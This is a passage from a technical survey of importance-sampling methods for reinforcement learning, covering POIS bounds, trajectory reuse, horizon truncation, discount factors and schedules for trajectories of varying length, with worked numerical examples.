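| Inverted pendulum | 10% | 20% |

A confidence level of 0% means δ = 1, which removes the penalty. For neural-network policies, the best δ for the action-based form was 0.99 (1% confidence) on all four tasks. On cart-pole, δ = 0.2 kept the effective sample size high, but the policy never reached the optimum. At δ = 1, the weights varied widely, performance also suffered, and the optimised objective reached values that no policy could achieve.

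The running example suggests why a conventional δ was impractical. With 100 trajectories of 500 steps in a batch, the search at δ = 0.05 would raise the share of A from 50% to only 50.1%. At δ = 0.4 it would reach 50.4%, and at δ = 0.99 about 52.6%. Visible progress from each batch therefore requires a large δ, which gives up most of the confidence in the bound.

Two further approximations weaken the bound. The action-based form relies on an estimated d2, and all the experiments used the largest observed reward in place of the largest possible one. If a rare, very bad outcome has not yet occurred, the penalty doesn't account for its size. In the algorithm, δ serves to tune the step size. Metelli and colleagues write that it has a precise statistical meaning as a confidence level, but that is true only of the theorem.

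### A bound that covers every candidate

A valid bound for the chosen policy has to hold for all the candidates at once. With a fixed list of K policies, it is enough to test each at δ/K, but Cantelli's inequality gives a wide margin when δ/K is small. At δ = 0.05, the margin is 4.4 times G_max · √(d2/n) for one policy and 143 times that quantity for all 1,024 sequences in the coin-toss example.

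Bounds that depend on the logarithm of 1/δ widen much less as δ shrinks. Metelli, Papini and colleagues (2020) give one for clipped weights in *Importance Sampling Techniques for Policy Optimization*, the longer journal version of the POIS paper. They set the cap at √(3 · n · d2 / (2 · ln(1/δ))), which rises as data accumulate. The margin is then 5.3 times G_max · √(d2/n) for one policy and 9.6 times for all 1,024. For a single policy, Cantelli's margin is smaller unless δ is below about 3%. The journal version still uses the Cantelli bound for POIS, because capping the weights makes the objective harder to optimise by gradient ascent.

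When policies have continuous parameters, there are infinitely many of them, so we cannot divide δ among them. The standard solution is a covering argument. We place a finite grid over the parameters, prove the bound at every grid point, and then show that neither the estimate nor the true value can change much between neighbouring points. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of parameters, but only its logarithm enters the bound, so the margin grows roughly with the square root of the number of parameters. This is acceptable for a linear policy with a few parameters, but for a neural network it could make the margin too wide to be useful.

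The alternative is to set data aside for testing the chosen policy, as HCPI does. POIS also collects fresh trajectories from every policy it chooses, and these give an unbiased estimate of that policy's return, but only once the policy is already running. This is harmless in a simulator but unacceptable in a hospital, where a bad policy could injure patients.

### Results in 2018

Metelli and colleagues compared POIS, using linear policies, with TRPO and PPO, two widely used algorithms that limit how far each update can move a policy. Both forms of POIS did clearly better on cart-pole. The parameter-based form also learned quickly on the double pendulum and performed best on acrobot, a two-link arm that must swing itself upright. The action-based form did worse on acrobot and learned more slowly on mountain car.

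For neural-network policies, the paper compares POIS with existing benchmark results. The benchmark included DDPG, which learns a value function from stored steps, and CEM, which samples many sets of parameters and shifts its sampling towards the best. Higher scores are better, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals over five runs.

| Algorithm | Cart-pole | Mountain car | Double pendulum | Swimmer |
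|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 4,870 ± 38 | −61.7 ± 0.9 | 4,412 ± 50 | 96.0 ± 0.2 |
| DDPG | 4,634 ± 88 | −288 ± 170 | 2,863 ± 154 | 85.8 ± 1.8 |
| Action-based POIS | 4,843 ± 13 | −63.7 ± 0.5 | 4,232 ± 190 | 88.7 ± 0.6 |
| CEM | 4,815 ± 5 | −66.0 ± 2.4 | 2,566 ± 179 | 68.8 ± 2.4 |
| Parameter-based POIS | 4,428 ± 139 | −78.9 ± 2.5 | 3,161 ± 959 | 76.8 ± 1.6 |

Action-based POIS had a higher average than DDPG on all four tasks and a slightly lower one than TRPO. REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method from 1992, beat action-based POIS on swimmer with 92.3. Parameter-based POIS and CEM each won two of their four comparisons. These were respectable results for an algorithm built around a statistical bound, though Metelli and colleagues tuned δ on the same five runs that they reported, which probably inflates POIS's results a little. In the journal version, they expected the more popular algorithms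 to remain better overall because those algorithms include more practical compromises.

On the inverted pendulum with a linear policy, TRPO and PPO outperformed both forms of POIS. Metelli and colleagues attributed this to POIS's weighting of whole trajectories. If a trajectory contains some good actions but ends badly, POIS gives those actions no credit, whereas TRPO and PPO weight each step separately and can learn from them. They suggested per-decision weights as a remedy.

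### Per-decision weights and older batches

The journal version applies that remedy in a third form, D-POIS, whose penalty sums a separate d2 for each step. With this penalty, the running example, scored by the share of A's, needs about 440 trajectories instead of 980 to show the improvement at 5 steps, 920 instead of 4,600 at 10, and 6,000 instead of 99,000 at 20. A later variant, TT-POIS, addresses the horizon by collecting trajectories of varying length.

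D-POIS learned faster than the action-based form on cart-pole and the double pendulum. With neural networks, the two scored similarly. D-POIS also failed on the inverted pendulum, which casts doubt on the original explanation. Its best δ there was 0.9999, so excessive caution does not seem to explain the failure either.

The journal version also let POIS learn from several past batches at once. If trajectories come from behaviour policies b₁ to b_J, with n_j from each and n in total, the new weight is

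w(τ) = p(τ|π) / [(n₁/n) · p(τ|b₁) + … + (n_J/n) · p(τ|b_J)]

Statisticians call this the balance heuristic. It treats the whole collection as a sample from one mixture of policies, so a trajectory gets a very large weight only if all the past policies were unlikely to produce it. If the target policy is one of the J policies, no weight can exceed n divided by the number of trajectories collected with the target policy.

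With these weights, the effective sample sizes add. Suppose the ten-step log has 1,000 trajectories from the original policy and 1,000 from one that picks A 64% of the time. For the target policy, which picks A 80% of the time, the first batch is equivalent to about 46 on-policy trajectories and the second to about 349. The combined 395 raise the Cantelli bound to about 0.58, above the original policy's 0.5. With data from the original policy alone, it would take about 4,600 trajectories to get the bound above 0.5.

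Metelli and colleagues tested this with the parameter-based form, collecting one trajectory at a time. Without older data, the algorithm failed on every task except mountain car. Keeping the last ten trajectories was enough for optimal performance on cart-pole. On the double pendulum, it helped considerably, but collecting ten fresh trajectories per update worked better. The inverted pendulum was again an exception, as keeping ten trajectories worked better than either keeping fifty or collecting ten fresh ones. Metelli et al. suggest that exploration helps on this task and that noisier estimates may happen to provide some.

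The proof for the combined weights assumes that the batches are independent, but in a real run the first batch determines which policy collects the second. Montenegro and colleagues show that this dependence can bias the balance heuristic even for a target policy chosen without looking at the data, because the denominator of an early trajectory's weight includes later policies that depend on that trajectory. The 0.58 above is therefore a valid lower bound only if the analyst fixed both the 64% policy and the target policy in advance.

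### Exploring instead of holding back

A penalty for distance discourages an algorithm from trying policies it has little data on, some of which may be excellent. OPTIMIST, which Papini, Metelli and colleagues published in 2019, turns the penalty into a bonus and picks the policy with the highest plausible return. As Metelli and colleagues explain, changing the sign alone would send the search towards policies with an infinite d2, so OPTIMIST clips the weights. The clipped objective is hard to optimise by gradient ascent, so OPTIMIST searches a grid of hyperpolicies instead.

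*Policy Optimization as Online Learning with Mediator Feedback* (Metelli, Papini and colleagues, 2020) proposes RANDOMIST, which explores by random choice instead of optimism. Every trajectory helps to evaluate every policy that could have produced it, whereas in an ordinary trial-and-error problem, trying one option reveals nothing about the others. With a finite set of policies, RANDOMIST's regret, the total return lost by not using the best policy from the start, grows at most logarithmically with time, and under some conditions it stops growing. That is a good guarantee for a simulator or a website, where early losses can be recovered later, but it does not protect the first patients treated under a bad policy.

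In *Reward-Free Policy Space Compression for Reinforcement Learning*, Mutti, Del Col and Restelli (2022) look for a small set of representative policies such that every policy in a class is close to at least one of them. They measure closeness by the Rényi divergence between the policies' distributions of state-action visits. A log collected with such a set could be used to evaluate any policy in the class with moderate state-visit weights, but finding the smallest set is computationally hard.

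### Reusing trajectories with a convergence guarantee

Montenegro and colleagues point out that POIS has no convergence proof, whereas their own algorithm, RT-PG, has one. At each iteration, RT-PG collects a new batch, estimates the gradient of the expected return from the batches of the last ω iterations, and takes a single step.

RT-PG gives every stored batch the same fixed share of the estimate, so the weights of early trajectories don't depend on later policies. It shrinks large weights with the smooth correction that Metelli, Russo and Restelli introduced, which adds a small bias that can be controlled in the analysis. The fixed shares also save memory, because the algorithm needs each trajectory's probability only under the policy that produced it and the current one, whereas the balance heuristic must store all recent policies and evaluate every trajectory under each of them.

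Target bias remains because the current policy depends on the stored data. Montenegro and colleagues handle it with a covering argument over a region of parameters certain to contain the current policy. The resulting bound on the gradient's error shrinks with the square root of the number of trajectories in all ω batches, whereas an ordinary policy gradient uses only the newest batch.

This makes learning faster in theory. Ignoring constants and logarithms, ordinary policy gradients need 1/ε² trajectories to reach a point where the squared length of the gradient is at most ε on average. The best earlier methods, which reuse old gradients, need 1/ε^1.5, and RT-PG needs 1/(ω · ε²), or 1/ε if it keeps all past trajectories. Making ε ten times smaller takes 100 times as many trajectories with the ordinary method, about 32 times as many with gradient reuse, and 10 times as many with full trajectory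 reuse. In experiments, a version of RT-PG that gives less weight to data from dissimilar policies outperformed the gradient-reuse methods even with partial reuse.

The theorem guarantees convergence to a point where the gradient of expected return is close to zero. This may not be the best policy, and individual steps may still make the policy worse. The theorem also assumes that d2 is below some constant D for every pair of policies in the class, and with partial reuse the required number of trajectories grows in proportion to D. For fixed policies that pick A between 50% and 80% of the time, D is about 87 for ten-step trajectories and about 5 billion for fifty-step ones.

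## Cutting the horizon and lowering the discount factor

The crudest way to stop d2 from growing with trajectory length is to count only the first h steps of each trajectory. Each weight then contains at most h ratios, but the estimate omits any reward the target policy receives after step h.

### Choosing where to stop

Suppose that every reward lies between 0 and 1 and that γ is below 1. The rewards after the first h steps can add at most

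γ^h + γ^(h+1) + γ^(h+2) + … = γ^h / (1 − γ)

to the return. An estimate that is right on average for the first h steps is therefore too low, on average, by at most this amount. Gradients have the same problem. As Sun, Zhang and Yang (2025) note in *A Variance-Reduced Cubic-Regularized Newton for Policy Optimization*, a gradient estimated from truncated trajectories is unbiased for the truncated return but biased for the full one.

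The bias bound shrinks quickly as the horizon grows. *Truncating Trajectories in Monte Carlo Reinforcement Learning* (Poiani, Metelli and Restelli, 2023) cites a standard result that a horizon of order 1/(1 − γ) times the logarithm of 1/ε brings the truncated return within ε of the full one. For ε = 0.1, the bound above requires 44 steps at γ = 0.9 and 688 at γ = 0.99. Collecting trajectories of that length from the target policy mostly takes computer time, but if they come from the behaviour policy in the running example, d2 is already about 750,000 at 44 steps.

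The largest possible return over h steps is (1 − γ^h)/(1 − γ), so the earlier variance bound gives

mean squared error ≤ [γ^h / (1 − γ)]² + [(1 − γ^h) / (1 − γ)]² · d2 / n

where d2 now covers only the first h steps. The table applies this to the running example with γ = 0.9, no final step and 1,000 trajectories. The target policy's expected return is 8 and the behaviour policy's is 5.

| Steps counted | Squared bias bound | Variance bound | Sum of the bounds | Exact error, whole-trajectory weights | Exact error, per-decision weights |
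|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34.9 | 0.08 | 34.9 | 22.4 | 22.3 |
| 10 | 12.2 | 0.9 | 13.1 | 8.6 | 7.9 |
| 13 | 6.5 | 3.0 | 9.5 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 36 | 38 | 33 | 1.4 |
| 50 | 0.003 | 470,000 | 470,000 | 418,000 | 12.7 |

The sum of the error bounds is smallest at 13 steps, where it is about 9.5. The last two columns give the exact mean squared errors, which are available only because the example is so simple. The best cut-off is also 13 steps with whole-trajectory weights, but it is 24 steps with per-decision weights, where the error is about 1.2. In that case, an analyst who relied on the bounds would cut the trajectories much too early.

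With whole-trajectory weights, even the best cut-off has a mean squared error of 6.8, only modestly better than the 9.0 from averaging the old policy's returns without weights. More data helps slowly, because a larger log mainly makes it worthwhile to count a few more steps. With 100,000 trajectories, the sum of the bounds is smallest at 22 steps, where it is about 1.7. A hundred times as much data has reduced this minimum by a factor of less than six.

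A cut-off is more useful for proving an improvement. When rewards cannot be negative, ignoring late rewards can only lower the return, so a valid lower bound on the truncated return is also valid for the full return. With the Cantelli bound at δ = 0.05, and assuming that the estimate equals its mean, showing that the target policy earns more than 5 takes about 61,000 trajectories if only the first 14 steps count, and about a billion if the first 50 do. A cut-off at nine steps is too early, because the target policy earns only 4.9 in those steps and no amount of data would be enough.

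If rewards can be negative, the analyst must also subtract the largest possible loss in the ignored steps. The analyst must choose the cut-off, like the cap on reweighted returns, without looking at the data used for the bound.

### A lower discount factor is not the same as a cut-off

Cutting the horizon keeps early rewards in full and drops later ones. Replacing γ with a smaller discount factor β shrinks every reward after the first, later ones more. This hardly helps control the variance when whole-trajectory weights are used, because every reward is still multiplied by the full product of ratios. It can help with per-decision weights if β is below about 0.857, the point at which the variance in the running example stops growing exponentially.

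With 1,000 trajectories, the best β is about 0.852, which gives a mean squared error of 7.7. The 24-step cut-off has a much lower error of 1.2. The lower discount factor does worse because it gives too little weight to rewards in the middle of the trajectory. A reward ten steps in, for example, is weighted by 0.20 instead of 0.35.

However, a wrong value can still lead to the right choice. In this example, every discount factor above 0 ranks the policies in the same order, since picking A more often is always better. The ranking can change when an action's reward comes late. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 now and another gives 2 after ten steps. At γ = 0.95 the delayed reward is worth 1.20, so waiting is better, but at β = 0.9 it is worth only 0.70.

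A discount factor in the definition of the return expresses how much the user cares about later rewards, so changing it changes the goal. If the discount factor is used only to reduce the variance of an estimate, it is a setting of the algorithm, and the user should judge the resulting policy by the original goal.

*Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* (Baxter and Bartlett, 2001) is a clear example of the second use, because its objective, the average reward per step, has no discount factor. Baxter and Bartlett estimate the gradient of this objective from a single long run by crediting each reward to the actions that came before it. Crediting all past actions makes the variance grow without limit. One remedy is to credit only the last n actions, which requires storing a gradient vector for each of them. Baxter and Bartlett instead multiply the accumulated credit by a factor β < 1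 at every step, which requires only one running total. With either method, crediting actions further back reduces the bias but raises the variance.

Their analysis also shows how long the memory should be. The bias is small if the memory's length, 1/(1 − β), exceeds the mixing time, which is roughly how long it takes for the starting state to stop affecting the process. At β = 0.9 the memory is about ten steps, which is long enough for a process that mixes in five steps but too short for one that takes a hundred. The estimate can be useful without being very accurate, as long as its average points within 90 degrees of the true gradient.

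### Why a short-sighted policy can win

Lowering the discount factor can greatly improve play in Tetris. Each line removed is worth the same whenever it happens, so the natural discount factor is 1. In *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor*, Petrik and Scherrer trained a player with approximate value iteration, which repeatedly updates an imperfect estimate of each position's value. The player removed about 4,000 lines per game when trained with a discount factor of 1, and a little over 20,000 when trained with one between 0.84 and 0.88.

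Standard error bounds predict some benefit from lowering the discount factor, because the bound on the approximation error falls faster than the loss from ignoring the future rises. Petrik and Scherrer show that these bounds are far too loose to explain the result. At a discount factor of 0.999, they can overstate the error a thousandfold. Their preferred explanation is that rewards in Tetris are sparse. The board is 10 squares wide and each piece covers 4, so completing a line takes 2.5 pieces on average. Errors in the value estimate arise at every move, so discounting removes more error than reward. This is plausible, but in their worked example the bounds favour a lower discount factor only if the approximation is nearly as bad as giving every position the same value.

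Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, explain the benefit as protection against overfitting. They consider a planner that estimates transition probabilities from data and then finds the best policy for the estimated model. The planner uses a guidance discount factor γ, but the policy is judged by an evaluation discount factor γ_eval, which is at least as high. If the rewards are known and lie between 0 and R_max, then with probability at least 1 − δ the loss compared with the best policy is at most

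R_max · [1/(1 − γ_eval) − 1/(1 − γ)] + [2 · R_max / (1 − γ)²] · √(ln(2 · S · A · K / δ) / 2n)

Here S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and n is the number of observed transitions for each state-action pair. K is the number of policies that could be optimal at discount factor γ for some set of transition probabilities.

The first term is the loss from planning short-sightedly, and it disappears when γ equals γ_eval. The second is the loss from an inaccurate model, and it grows with γ, partly because K does. At γ = 0, if no actions tie, the only candidate is the policy that takes the highest immediate reward in each state. With 10 states and 2 actions there are 1,024 deterministic policies, and for a high enough γ at least 256 of them could be optimal, unless every state offers the same maximum reward. A short-sighted planner chooses among fewer policies, so it has fewer ways to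 be misled by noise.

The bound is too pessimistic to use for choosing γ. If γ_eval is 0.99, planning with 0.98 adds 50 · R_max to the bound, which is half the largest possible return. But the trade-off it describes appeared in experiments. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random processes with 10 states and 2 actions, set γ_eval to 0.99 and gave the planner between 5 and 50 trajectories of ten steps. The best guidance discount factor averaged between 0.4 and 0.65, and it rose with the amount of data. Values chosen by cross-validation did nearly as well as the best fixed value at each sample size.

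They found the same pattern with a planner that simulates possible futures up to a fixed depth. An intermediate depth always gave the highest return, and the best depth increased as the number of simulations rose from 5,000 to 100,000. So a hard cut-off and a lower discount factor can both reduce overfitting, and the best setting for each depends on how much data there is.

For one family of algorithms, it is possible to say exactly what a lower discount factor does. Temporal-difference learning moves the estimated value V(s) of a state towards the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that running it with γ instead of γ_eval gives the same sequence of estimates as keeping γ_eval and adding a penalty of

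λ · V(s)², where λ = (γ_eval − γ) / (2γ)

provided the rewards are multiplied by γ_eval/γ and the learning rate by γ/γ_eval. Going from 0.99 to 0.9, for example, amounts to a penalty with λ = 0.05 and rewards 10% larger. The penalty pulls large value estimates towards zero, which dampens estimates that are large only by chance. A state that rarely appears in the data gets little of this correction, and one that never appears gets none.

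Amit and colleagues tested this on random four-by-four grids. Lowering the discount factor helped most when data were scarce, when they covered the states evenly, and when the process mixed slowly. An ordinary penalty on the squared parameters worked about as well, so discounting had no particular advantage as a way to reduce variance on these small problems.

The result for slow mixing seems to conflict with Baxter and Bartlett's advice to use a longer memory in that case. The amount of data probably explains the difference. Amit and colleagues had two trajectories of 50 steps in that experiment, so variance was the main problem. In a long simulation, bias matters more relative to variance.

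### Filling in the missing tail

Ignoring late rewards is equivalent to assuming they are zero. A learned model of the environment can usually provide a better estimate. In the running example with 13 steps, suppose a model fitted to separate data predicts that the target policy earns 7 from any point onwards, and the true value is 8. Adding 0.9¹³ × 7, or about 1.8, to the estimate reduces its bias from −2.0 to −0.25 and its mean squared error from 6.8 to 2.7.

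Filling in the tail also lowers the best cut-off to 6 steps, where the error is 0.39. Using the model alone would give an error of 1, so combining an imperfect model with a few importance weights works better than using either alone.

In *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas and Brunskill (2016) built an estimator called MAGIC on this idea. For a range of values of j, it estimates the rewards up to step j with importance weights and the later ones with a model. As j increases, the variance rises and the bias from the model's errors falls. MAGIC takes a weighted average of these estimates, with the shares chosen to minimise the estimated variance plus the squared bias.

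The bias is hard to estimate because it depends on the true return, which is unknown. MAGIC computes a confidence interval around the estimate that uses all the importance weights, and uses each shorter estimate's distance from that interval as an estimate of its bias. With little data, the interval is wide and most of the distances are zero, so MAGIC gives more weight to the estimates with low variance. As data accumulate, the interval narrows, and MAGIC gives less weight to estimates that rely on a biased model.

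In simulations, MAGIC roughly matched the better of its two components, though it was slightly worse than an accurate model used alone. It beat every other method on a problem where the state was partly hidden early in the trajectory and fully visible later, as it might be for a tutoring system that starts out unsure what a student knows. MAGIC could use importance weights for the early steps, where the model was wrong, and the model for the rest. A version that could only mix an estimate using weights throughout with one using the model throughout did relatively poorly. The problem suits MAGIC, which always applies the weights first and the model afterwards. It would presumably do less well if the state became hidden towards the end.

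Very long trajectories could also make MAGIC's bias estimate wrong. If the log contains none of the rare trajectories with large weights, a bootstrap interval can be narrow and far from the truth, and MAGIC would then measure the model's bias against the wrong value. MAGIC is also designed for accuracy rather than safety. An analyst who wants a lower confidence bound cannot simply add the model's prediction for the tail, because the model may be too optimistic. When rewards cannot be negative, counting the tail as zero is inaccurate but cannot overestimate the return.

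### Keeping late rewards and dropping old weights

Sometimes the analyst can shorten the weights and keep all the rewards. Split the per-decision weight of a reward r into the product u of the older ratios and the product v of the recent ones. Since u has a mean of 1,

mean of u · v · r = mean of v · r + covariance of u and v · r

so dropping the older ratios introduces a bias exactly as large as the covariance, with the opposite sign. If what happened long ago has no bearing on the present reward, the covariance is zero and the old ratios add only noise. In the running example, each reward depends only on the current action. Keeping just the current ratio gives a mean squared error of 0.003 with no cut-off at all, compared with 1.2 for the best cut-off.

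Guo, Thomas and Brunskill (2017), in *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, turn this into an algorithm called INCRIS, which keeps only the latest k ratios and uses estimates of the covariance to choose k. Dropping the earlier ratios can bias the estimate when an early action has lasting effects. Suppose the first action decides whether every later reward is 1 or 0, and those rewards average 0.5 under the old policy and 0.8 under the target policy. Without the first action's ratio, the estimate for them is 0.5 instead of 0.8. The covariance would reveal this, but the analyst has to estimate the covariance from the same noisy weights, so the test is probably least reliable on long trajectories, where it is most needed.

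Knowledge of the task can better justify cutting a trajectory. One of Guo and colleagues' examples is a simulated taxi that picks up a passenger who is equally likely to be at any of four places. The taxi's position just after the pick-up is therefore equally likely to be any of the four, however it drives. The rewards after that point can be weighted without the ratios from before it, which splits one long trajectory into two shorter ones.

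Importance sampling can also be applied to policies that choose among options, which are fixed routines lasting several steps. If both policies use the same routines and differ only in how often they choose each one, the estimate needs one ratio per routine instead of one per step. With 30 steps and routines of at least 3 steps, the worst-case growth of the variance falls from 2³⁰, about a billion, to 2¹⁰, about a thousand. In a version of the taxi task with noisy observations, this reduced the mean squared error by about a factor of ten. The method works only if the behaviour policy also chose whole routines, a condition few existing logs would meet.

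### When the only reward comes at the end

Cutting all trajectories at the same earlier step fails completely if the only reward comes at the last step, as with patient survival or the result of a game, because every policy then gets an estimated return of zero. Per-decision weights don't help either, because the single reward is still multiplied by the ratios of all the steps before it. A lower discount factor shrinks the signal and the noise in the same proportion if all trajectories have the same length. If lengths vary, it also favours policies that finish quickly, which would be perverse if the trajectory ends with a patient's death. Schedules that stop most trajectories early but let some run to the end can stay unbiased here, though few trajectories reach the reward.

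An advantage of a single final reward is that the return stays small however long the trajectory is. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) analyses how this affects policy gradients when the data come from the current policy, so no importance weights are needed. For a trajectory with H actions, the gradient estimate is the return times a sum of H vectors, one for each action. Each vector has a mean of zero given the past, so the cross terms cancel on average, and the average squared length of the sum grows at most in proportion to H. If the return lies between 0 and 1, the variance of the estimate also grows at most in proportion to H. If rewards accumulate, the return itself can be as large as H, and the standard bound on the variance grows with H³. Going from 5 steps to 200 multiplies the first bound by 40 and the second by 64,000. Both are only upper limits, but even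 the second grows much more slowly than the variance from reweighting old data, which grows exponentially with H.

Wei and colleagues also tested when it helps to estimate the later rewards in a trajectory with a critic, a learned predictor of future reward. They compared PPO, which uses a critic in their version, with GRPO, which instead compares each trajectory's reward with the average for others from the same starting point. A critic reduces variance but adds bias, and larger batches reduce only the variance. On a pendulum task with a single final reward, longer trajectories required larger batches before the critic's bias outweighed the reduction in variance. GRPO overtook the version of PPO that relied most on its critic at batches of 4 trajectories for 5 steps, 256 for 25 steps and 65,536 for 200 steps. On a more complex task with 200 steps, the two versions of PPO that relied less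 on the critic were still ahead of GRPO at the largest batch size.

When a language model reasons before answering, each token is a step, and the reward comes late because it depends on the final answer. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained such models with a length limit and gave zero reward to any answer that exceeded it. Before training, they sampled 16 answers to each of 512 questions and measured how much the rewards varied among answers to the same question. With limits of 16,000, 12,000, 8,000 and 4,000 tokens, the variance was 0.29, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.40, respectively. Cutting trajectories short raised the variance instead of lowering it, because chance also affected whether an answer finished in time.

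A reward of 0 or 1 cannot have a variance as high as 0.40, so these figures presumably describe rewards that GRPO has rescaled within each group of 16. The rescaled variance is 1 if the group contains both right and wrong answers and 0 if all 16 get the same reward. If so, the share of questions with mixed results rose from 29% to 40%. The trend could not continue indefinitely, because with a limit so short that no answer finished, every reward and the variance would be zero, and there would be nothing to learn from.

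Something close to this happened early in training, when all 16 answers to about half of the questions got zero reward. Liu and colleagues replaced questions on which all 16 answers got the same reward, rescaled rewards across the whole batch instead of within each group, and loosened the cap on changes to token probabilities. With these changes, a 7-billion-parameter model's answers became more than 70% shorter with no loss of accuracy. The bias from truncation was harmless here because the limit changed the task to answering correctly within 4,000 tokens, which is what the developers wanted.

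### Time limits and true endings

More often, a time limit is only a convenience. A simulator may stop after a fixed number of steps so that the learner sees varied starting points, although the real task would go on. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) argues that algorithms must then distinguish reaching the limit from reaching a true ending. After a true ending, such as a robot falling over, future reward is zero. At a time limit, the learner should use its estimated value for the state it has reached, which is another way to account for rewards after the cutoff.

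The mistake affects more than the last step. Suppose a temporal-difference learner evaluates the target policy in the running example from runs that stop after 13 steps. The process has a single state, whose true value is 8. If the learner treats the limit as a true ending, one update in 13 assumes that nothing follows, and the estimate V settles where

V = 0.8 + 0.9 · (12/13) · V

which gives about 4.7. If it uses its own estimate at the limit as well, the factor 12/13 disappears and V settles at 8.

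Some time limits are part of the task, as in a game with a clock. The value of a position then depends on the time left. In the running example, the value is 0.8 with one step left and about 6.0 with thirteen. If the state doesn't include the time left, a learner has to give both cases the same value. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* therefore recommends including it, which improved performance substantially in its experiments.

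In medical records, a patient's death is a true ending, but a transfer to another hospital ends only the record. An analyst who assigns both zero future reward will undervalue any policy that keeps patients alive long enough to be transferred.

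## Collecting trajectories of different lengths from one budget

Ending every trajectory at the same early step loses all the later rewards. An analyst with a simulator can instead end most trajectories early and let a few run to the horizon. Poiani and colleagues work out how many trajectories of each length to collect from a fixed budget of simulator steps.

Analysts usually run every trajectory to the horizon. If the horizon is three steps, a budget of 300 steps gives 100 trajectories, and so 100 samples of each of the three rewards. But at γ = 0.5 the third reward counts only a quarter as much as the first, so it may be better to restart the simulator more often and collect more samples of the first reward. This only works when the analyst is collecting new data. In existing data, such as hospital records, the trajectory lengths are already fixed.

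### Averaging each step separately

A data collection schedule says how many trajectories of each length to collect. Let nₜ be the number of trajectories that include step t. These counts can never rise with t, because a trajectory that includes the third step also includes the first two. Poiani and colleagues divide each reward by the count for its own step:

estimate = sum, over all trajectories and all their steps, of γᵗ · rₜ / nₜ

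This is the same as averaging the rewards at each step, discounting the averages, and adding them up. If all trajectories have the same length, the result is the ordinary average return.

The estimate is unbiased as long as the analyst fixes the schedule before collecting any data and at least one trajectory reaches the horizon, because the average reward at each step then has the correct expected value, however few samples it uses. Shortening only some of the trajectories therefore adds no bias, unlike cutting them all off at the same step. It reduces variance at the early steps and increases it at the late ones.

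If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the data come from the target policy itself, then with probability at least 1 − δ

|estimate − J(π)| ≤ √( ½ · ln(2/δ) · Σ cₜ/nₜ ), where cₜ = γᵗ · (γᵗ + γᵗ⁺¹ − 2γᵀ) / (1 − γ)

This is a version of Hoeffding's inequality for trajectories of unequal length. The coefficient cₜ can be written as γ²ᵗ plus 2γᵗ times the sum of all later discounts. The first term accounts for noise in the reward at step t, and the second allows for rewards in the same trajectory rising and falling together. If t′ is later than t, then nₜ′ trajectories include both steps, and the pair contributes nₜ′ · γᵗ · γᵗ′ / (nₜ · nₜ′). Since nₜ′ cancels, only more samples of the earlier step can reduce this contribution. Early steps therefore deserve more samples even without discounting.

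For a given budget, the interval is narrowest when the number of samples at step t is proportional to the square root of cₜ. An extra sample at step t reduces the sum by about cₜ/nₜ², so this proportion makes the reduction equal at every step. For T = 3, γ = 0.5 and 300 steps, the rule gives the following counts.

| Step | cₜ | √cₜ | Samples under the schedule | Samples with full trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
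| First | 2.5 | 1.58 | 187 | 100 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.71 | 84 | 100 |
| Third | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 29 | 100 |

The analyst runs 103 trajectories of one step, 55 of two steps and 29 of three. At δ = 0.05 the interval is the estimate ±0.199, about 16% narrower than the ±0.238 from 100 full trajectories. Full trajectories would need about 428 steps to reach ±0.199.

The counts must be whole numbers, so Poiani and colleagues round them down and give the leftover steps to the earliest positions. They prove that the resulting interval is at most √2 times as wide as the narrowest one any schedule could give. The factor of √2 covers the worst case of rounding, in which a step that should have nearly two samples gets one. With larger counts, rounding widens the interval much less, and in the three-step example by far less than 1%.

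### How much the schedule saves

To estimate the return to within ε, full trajectories need a number of steps of order

T · ln(2/δ) / [(1 − γ)² · ε²]

The schedule needs the smaller of this number and

ln(2/δ) / [(1 − γ)³ · ε²]

so it has the advantage once T exceeds about 1/(1 − γ). These expressions leave out constants, but the formula for the interval gives the saving directly. The table assumes a budget large enough for rounding not to matter.

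| Discount factor | Horizon | Steps needed with full trajectories, as a multiple of the schedule's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 44 | 2.4 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 688 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 100 | 1.1 |

The horizons of 44 and 688 steps keep the bias caused by ignoring all later rewards below 0.1. At these horizons the saving is useful but moderate, and the schedule helps more when the analyst wants a much smaller bias. At γ = 0.9, extending the horizon from 44 to 100 steps reduces the largest possible bias from 0.097 to 0.0003. For the same interval width, this extension takes 132% more steps with full trajectories but only 7% more with the schedule, which runs few trajectories that far.

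Poiani and colleagues tested the schedule on a simple two-action problem with horizons of 100, 1,000 and 2,000 steps, averaging the squared error over 100 runs. The benefit grew as the horizon lengthened or the discount factor fell, as the formula predicts. They found the same pattern with importance weights, but that test was easy. The behaviour policy chose each action half the time and the target policy chose them 49% and 51% of the time, so d2 was only about 2.2 even at 2,000 steps.

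### TT-POIS

With data from a behaviour policy, each trajectory needs an importance weight, but only for the steps it contains. Let m_h be the number of trajectories of length h, d2(h) the second moment of their weights, and φ_h the sum of γᵗ/nₜ over their steps. The Cantelli bound becomes

J(π) ≥ estimate − √( [(1 − δ)/δ] · Σ m_h · φ_h² · d2(h) )

The best schedule for this bound depends on d2(h), which is unknown before data collection. Poiani and colleagues therefore replace every d2(h) with its value at the full horizon, which is at least as large. This constant does not affect which schedule is best, and the square-root rule again gives the schedule. After collecting the data, they return to the tighter bound, which uses a separate d2 for each length.

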